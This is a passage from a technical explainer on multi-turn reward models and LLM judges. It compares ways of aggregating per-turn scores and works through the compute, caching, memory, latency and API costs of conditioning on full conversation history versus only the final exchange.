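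|---|---|---|---|
| Last turn only | 6 | 9 | B |
| Mean | 7.25 | 6.25 | A |
| Minimum | 6 | 1 | A |
| Weighted, each turn counts twice as much as the one before | 6.87 | 7.93 | B |
| Weighted, each turn counts half as much as the one before | 7.33 | 4.07 | A |

Researchers use several of these rules. *CM2* (2026) averages checklist scores over the turns to get one reward for training agents that use tools. An average is simple, but one terrible reply barely changes it in a long conversation. If one of 40 replies scores 0 instead of 8, the mean falls by only 0.2.

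*UniDial-EvalKit* (2026), a toolkit for testing chatbots, uses the minimum turn score by default so that one failed turn lowers the score of the whole dialogue. This suits conversations in which a single mistake can delete someone's photos. The minimum is also sensitive to the judge's errors. If the judge wrongly gives a very low mark to 5% of good replies, about 19% of good four-turn conversations will contain at least one such mark, as will 64% of 20-turn ones. In reinforcement learning, the minimum also gives no credit for improving any reply except the worst.

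A weighted sum requires deciding which turns matter most, and researchers disagree. *SKG-Eval* (2026) gives later turns more weight, arguing that a plain average is unfair to conversations that improve and too lenient towards those that get worse. *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026) cites earlier research in which the first turns disproportionately affected how people perceived a conversation, and reports both weighted and unweighted results. A developer with labels for whole conversations can learn the weights by applying the Bradley-Terry loss to the weighted sums. This is safer than choosing them by intuition, though no fixed set of weights can reproduce the minimum.

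All these rules assume that a 7 in one turn means the same as a 7 in another. A fixed checklist makes this plausible, but a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss can add any amount to a reply's score based on the context alone. Suppose such a model gave the scores above, plus 3 extra points for every reply to a courteous message. If B's user was courteous from turn 2 onwards and A's user never was, B's mean would rise from 6.25 to 8.5 and B would overtake A.

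One remedy is to generate several alternative replies at each turn and subtract their average score from the actual reply's score. This removes the added points but requires generating and scoring the alternatives.

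## What reading the full history costs

Each extra score takes compute, and the amount depends on how much text the reward model reads. In a ten-turn conversation where each turn has a 100-token message and a 300-token reply, a final-pair model reads 400 tokens to score the last reply, and a history-conditioned model reads all 4,000.

The gap can be wider when a developer wants a score for all ten replies. With a separate full-history call for each reply, the first call takes 400 tokens, the second 800 and the tenth 4,000. For T turns of L tokens each, the total is:

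L(1 + 2 + … + T) = LT(T + 1)/2

If a conversation has ten turns of 400 tokens each, a reward model that scores every turn reads 22,000 tokens in total with the full history, compared with 4,000 with only the latest message and reply. With 20 turns, the totals are 84,000 and 8,000.

The developer can also run the conversation through the reward model once and read a score at the end of each reply, which takes 4,000 tokens. Under causal attention, the vector at the end of turn 4 doesn't depend on turns 5 to 10, so the score there matches the one from a separate call that stops at turn 4, as long as the input up to that token is identical, including any end marker. The reward model needs training examples that end at early turns as well as late ones, since scores at tokens where it wasn't trained to give them are mostly noise.

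Some serving software already returns an output for every token, so a developer can pick out the outputs at the tokens where replies end. One example is vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models. Its *Pooling Models* documentation lists the reward function under a task that classifies every token.

### From tokens to compute

A model with P parameters performs about 2P arithmetic operations per token, because each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Attention adds more, since every token also attends to all the tokens before it. For n tokens, ℓ layers and vectors of d numbers, the total is roughly:

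operations = 2Pn + 2ℓdn²

For a 7-billion-parameter model with the same 32 layers and 4,096-number vectors as Eurus-RM, the first term is 5.6 trillion operations for 400 tokens and 56 trillion for 4,000. The attention term is 0.04 trillion for 400 tokens and 4.2 trillion for 4,000. Ten times as many tokens therefore require about 10.7 times as much compute. At 40,000 tokens, the attention term is 75% as large as the first term, and the two are equal at about 53,000 tokens.

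Training takes about three times as much computation per token as scoring, because it also requires computing gradients. One pass through 100,000 preference pairs of this length processes 800 million tokens with the history and 80 million without it. On a GPU that sustains 300 trillion operations per second, that takes a little over 30 hours with the history and about three without it. A developer does this only once, so for a heavily used reward model the computation needed for scoring matters more.

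### Sharing the history between candidates

A reward model often scores several replies to the same context. Scoring eight replies in separate calls takes 8 × 4,000 = 32,000 tokens with the history and 8 × 400 = 3,200 without it. But the first 3,700 tokens of each full-history call are the same context, and their vectors don't depend on the reply that follows, so the reward model needs to process them only once.

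Prefix caching does this by storing the context's keys and values, the vectors through which later tokens attend to earlier ones. With N candidates, the number of tokens to process becomes:

- with the history: 3,700 + 300N
- without the history: 100 + 300N

Because the reward model reads the history once, the history adds 3,600 tokens however many candidates there are. Eight candidates now take 6,100 tokens with the history and 2,500 without it, so the ratio falls from 10 to about 2.4. The ratio is 6.1 for two candidates and 1.2 for 64.

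vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* explains how the software finds the shared part. vLLM divides the stored keys and values into blocks and labels each block with a hash, a short code computed from the block's tokens and everything before them. A new request reuses the blocks whose labels match, starting from the beginning of the input. vLLM caches only full blocks, so with 16 tokens per block, the 3,700-token context fills 231 blocks and each candidate has to recompute the last four tokens. When memory runs short, vLLM discards the blocks that have gone unused for longest. The scores should stay the same, because caching doesn't change a model's outputs.

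Reward models may not get this benefit automatically. An older version of vLLM's *Pooling Models* said that most vLLM features did not apply to these models. A developer can check by sending the same long context twice with different replies and seeing whether the second call is faster.

The savings can be even larger if the software keeps the cache from one turn to the next. Suppose the chatbot generates eight candidates at each of the ten turns and sends the user the best one. The table shows how many tokens the reward model processes over the whole conversation.

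| | With history | Without history | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No caching | 176,000 | 32,000 | 5.5 |
| Cache shared between candidates | 43,000 | 25,000 | 1.7 |
| Cache also kept between turns | 25,000 | 25,000 | 1.0 |

In the last row, the reward model has already processed the history before turn 10 begins, including the reply it chose in turn 9. The only new text is the latest message and eight candidate replies, which a final-pair model also has to read.

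Truncating the history can prevent cache reuse. If the developer drops the oldest turn whenever a new one arrives, every input starts at a different place and the cached blocks no longer match. OpenAI warns that truncating or summarising earlier turns can reset its own cache. Dropping several turns at once, less often, keeps the start of the input the same for longer.

### Memory and waiting time

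Processing the same number of tokens takes more compute with the full history, because the replies still attend to the cached history. In the eight-candidate example, counting attention raises the ratio from 2.4 to about 2.7.

The cache also takes up memory. If each of the 32 layers stores 1,024 numbers for a token's key and 1,024 for its value, at two bytes per number, one token needs about 131 kilobytes. A 4,000-token conversation then takes 0.52 gigabytes, and a 400-token final pair takes 0.05. A GPU with 66 gigabytes free after loading the model could hold about 125 full conversations or 1,250 final pairs. A reward model that only returns a score also needs this storage, at least while it reads the input. According to AWS's documentation, models that produce no text skip the generation step, but attention still has to read the keys and values of earlier tokens.

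A cache kept between turns takes up memory while the user reads and types. In *Raincheck*, Huang and colleagues examined 102 gaps between messages in chats that included images. The median gap was about 101 seconds, and 72.5% lasted at least a minute. A busy server may evict the cached blocks to make room for other conversations before the user replies.

Waiting time depends on how much work remains once the candidates are ready. At 300 trillion operations per second, scoring eight candidates takes about 1.6 seconds with uncached history, 0.31 seconds with a shared cache and 0.12 seconds with final pairs that share their user message. If the reward model reads the history while the chatbot is still writing, only the replies are left to process, which takes about 0.13 seconds with the history and 0.11 seconds without it. These figures ignore queues and other delays, but they suggest that a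 well-designed system can read the history with little extra waiting.

### Scoring all the candidates in one pass

The model in *You Only Judge Once* puts the prompt and all the candidates into a single input, with a separator between replies, and reads a score at the last token of each reply. Training uses a version of the Bradley-Terry loss for more than two replies:

loss = −log( e^(r_best) / (e^(r_1) + … + e^(r_N)) )

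For two replies, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. Later replies can attend to earlier ones, so the model can compare candidates directly. But a reply's score may then depend on its position, so the researchers shuffled the order of the replies during training.

Yang and colleagues ran a 4-billion-parameter model on one H100 GPU and found that scoring two candidates in a single pass was about 1.9 times faster than scoring them in separate passes. With four candidates, a single pass was 3.9 times faster on questions about videos and 2.0 times faster on questions about images. The gain was larger for videos because their shared prompts were longer. Video inputs averaged about 12,500 tokens, most of them shared, while image inputs averaged about 2,600, and replies made up more of that total. For the ten-turn conversation, four candidates would take 4,900 tokens in one pass instead of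 16,000.

These speedups are relative to separate passes that each reprocess the prompt. Prefix caching would remove most of this repetition. With eight candidates, the single pass processes 6,100 tokens plus a few separators, almost exactly as many as separate calls with a shared cache would, so accuracy is the stronger argument for the design.

How much accuracy improves when a model scores all replies in a single pass depends on the starting model. Trained on the same 73,000 examples, the single-pass version of Molmo2-4B averaged 64.8% over six benchmarks, and the version that scored replies separately averaged 54.0%. For Qwen3-VL-4B, the averages were 65.1% and 63.0%, and the separate version was better on three of the six. All these tests used images or videos, and the accuracy tests had at most four replies, so they don't show how well single-pass scoring would work with a long dialogue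 and eight replies.

An LLM judge can use a similar shortcut. To rank eight replies, it could compare every pair, which takes 28 calls of 4,300 tokens each, or 120,400 tokens without caching. It could instead read all eight in one prompt and name the best, which takes about 6,100 tokens. Yang and colleagues compared the two methods using four replies to each question about an image. GPT-5 picked the best reply 87.1% of the time with pairs and 87.5% with one prompt. R1-Reward, a smaller judge trained to reason before answering, fell from 58.8% with pairs to 40.0% with one prompt. The single-prompt method is therefore worth testing before a developer relies on it.

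### What LLM judges cost

Language model providers charge by the token and discount cached input. The table shows the input cost of judging 1,000 sets of eight candidates from the ten-turn example, with one call per candidate. It uses late-2026 prices from Anthropic's *Pricing* and from OpenAI.

| Judge | Full history, no cache | Full history, cached | Final pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $64.00 | $16.64 | $6.40 |
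| GPT-6 Sol | $64.00 | $19.23 | $6.40 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna | $3.20 | $0.96 | $0.32 |

Caching the context costs 1.25 times the ordinary input price for all four judges. Reading it back costs 0.05 times the ordinary price for Sonnet and 0.1 times for the others. With caching, the full history costs 2.6 to 3.0 times as much as final pairs, instead of ten times. Final pairs get no discount because a 100-token message is too short to cache. OpenAI's minimum, for example, is 1,024 tokens for its recent models.

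The table excludes the cost of the judge's instructions and written answer. If Sonnet writes 200 tokens about each candidate, the output adds $16 to both totals, bringing them to $32.64 with the full history and $22.40 with only the final turn. With that output included, reading the full history raises the bill by about 46%.

Developers can lose the caching discount if they arrange the prompt badly. By default, OpenAI saves the input up to the end of the latest message for its recent models. If that message contains both the history and a candidate reply, the saved text includes the reply and won't match the input for the next candidate. Developers can avoid this by marking the end of the context as the point to save and putting anything that changes between calls after it. Even then, a request may miss the cache, because OpenAI stores caches on individual machines and may send requests to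 other machines when traffic exceeds about 15 requests per minute.

Very long histories can also raise the price per token. Anthropic charges five times as much per token for Haiku 5.5 when the prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, and cached tokens count towards that threshold.

### Three uses with different costs

**Reinforcement learning** needs the most scores, but scoring is only part of the compute. Suppose the chatbot and reward model in the eight-candidate example are the same size. The chatbot processes 6,100 tokens to read the context once and write the replies. Updating its weights on the eight 4,000-token conversations takes as much compute as reading another 96,000 tokens. Switching the reward model from final pairs to full history raises total compute by about 27% without caching and 3.4% with it.

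The benefit here may also be larger than pairwise accuracy suggests. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, and a final-pair model doesn't score a response higher for accounting for the peanut allergy. Over thousands of updates, the chatbot could learn to ignore earlier remarks. This systematic error would do more damage than an occasional random one.

**Best-of-N while a user waits** is more sensitive to delays, so it helps to process the history in advance. OpenAI's "prewarm" setting lets LLM judges process the context before there is anything to judge. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* says that caching can cut the time to the first output token by up to 80%. Such maximums come from favourable cases, usually very long prompts.

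**Offline grading of logs** has no deadline, but each context usually comes with only one reply, so the cost of reading the history can't be split across several candidates. Anthropic halves its prices for requests that can wait. At that rate, reading 100,000 logged conversations of 4,000 tokens costs $20 with Haiku 5.5 and $400 with Sonnet 5.5, compared with $2 and $40 for final pairs. With Haiku, the $18 saved by reading only final pairs is hardly worth the risk of misjudging replies that depend on earlier turns.

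If the developer wants a grade for every turn, successive calls share text. The automatic setting described in Anthropic's *Prompt caching* extends the saved text as a conversation grows. Ten calls then process about 4,000 new tokens and read the rest from the cache, if they run in order and the text is long enough to cache.

### Reading the history only when it matters

A cascade uses a cheap model first and a more expensive one only when needed. Suppose a final-pair model scores every reply, and a history-conditioned model scores again in the 20% of cases that a router selects. The average cost per reply is:

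400 + 0.2 × 4,000 = 1,200 tokens

Without caching, the cascade uses 70% fewer tokens than always reading the history. Caching makes the saving smaller. With caching and eight candidates, the cascade averages 2,500 + 0.2 × 6,100 = 3,720 tokens, 39% fewer than the 6,100 used by always reading the history.

The router has to detect whether the history would change which reply is better. Selecting only the cases where the final-pair model gives the candidates similar scores would miss confident errors, such as the clearly higher score it gave the peanut butter reply.

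The router can easily spot a final message like "Make it shorter", but a standing constraint may not appear in the final message, so the router also needs information from the history. A small classifier could read each user message once, when it arrives, and flag any that contain a lasting requirement or a correction. This takes about 100 tokens per turn. But it may flag many conversations. Tannenbaum's keyword rules found a requirement missing from the final message in 44.8% of PRISM conversations, and if the router selected all of those, average token use would be about 2,200.

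Accuracy depends on which pairs the router selects. In the earlier example, the 3.75-point gain came entirely from the 15% of pairs that depend on history. A router that selects 20% of pairs, including four-fifths of the history-dependent ones, keeps 3 points of that gain. Selecting 20% at random would keep only 0.75 points.

A cascade can be more accurate than always reading the history. If reading the history lowers accuracy by 2.2 points on pairs where it is irrelevant, always reading it gives a net gain of about 1.9 points. The cascade reads irrelevant history on only 8% of all pairs, so its net gain is 2.8 points.

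The router should also send all the candidates for a context to the same model, because scores from two different reward models aren't comparable.

### When the gain is worth the tokens

Let g be the increase in the share of correct decisions, k the extra tokens per decision, p the price of a token and V the value of getting one more decision right. Reading the history is worthwhile when:

V × g > p × k

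Suppose an LLM judge compares two replies in one prompt, so the history adds 3,600 tokens. With Sonnet 5.5, those tokens cost $0.0072. If accuracy rises by 3.75 points, each additional correct decision costs $0.0072/0.0375, or about 19 cents. With Haiku 5.5, it costs about one cent, assuming the same gain. If the gain is only one point, the cost rises to 72 cents with Sonnet and about four cents with Haiku.

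A developer could spend the money on something else, so they should compare the accuracy gained per token. A gain of 3.75 points for 3,600 tokens is about one point per 1,000 tokens.

**Generating more candidates** is one alternative to reading the history in best-of-N selection. If the chatbot and the reward model are the same size, generating and scoring another reply takes about 600 tokens, so 3,600 tokens are enough for six more. For the same number of tokens, the developer can score eight candidates with the history or 14 without it.

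A rough calculation puts these two options almost level. Assume that reply quality and reward scores follow normal distributions. The best of eight replies is then on average 1.42 standard deviations better than a typical one, and the best of 14 is 1.70 better. A reward model with 75% pairwise accuracy captures about 71% of that advantage. If the final-pair model does equally well in 85% of conversations and only guesses in the other 15%, it captures about 60% on average:

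- eight candidates with the history: 0.71 × 1.42 = 1.01
- 14 candidates without it: 0.60 × 1.70 = 1.02

With a larger initial set of candidates, reading the history helps more than adding candidates. Going from 32 to 38 barely improves the best reply, so the final-pair model reaches only 1.29, compared with 1.46 for 32 candidates with the history. Even at eight candidates, where the two options nearly tie overall, extra candidates don't help at all in the conversations that depend on history, because the final-pair model still chooses at random.

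**A larger reward model** is the other alternative. With eight cached candidates, the compute used to read the history could instead run a final-pair model about 2.4 times as large. In Nikulkov's tests, moving from an 8-billion to a 32-billion-parameter model raised accuracy from 90.3% to 93.5%. If accuracy grows with the logarithm of size, a model 2.4 times as large would gain about 2 points. That is less than the 3.75 points gained from reading the history in the worked case, but about the same as the gain if the model uses the history only half as well.

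Without caching, the same compute could run a final-pair model ten times as large, which might gain 5 points. A developer who can't share the history between candidates may therefore do better on average with the larger model, though it still won't have the information about the allergy.

These comparisons include either all of the history or none of it, but a reward model can also read part of it. In Dou and colleagues' deletion test, the first half of the context added almost nothing to accuracy, so the later text contributed far more per token. A developer can measure this for a particular product by training or testing with zero, one, three and nine earlier turns and plotting accuracy against tokens processed, with a separate curve for history-dependent pairs.
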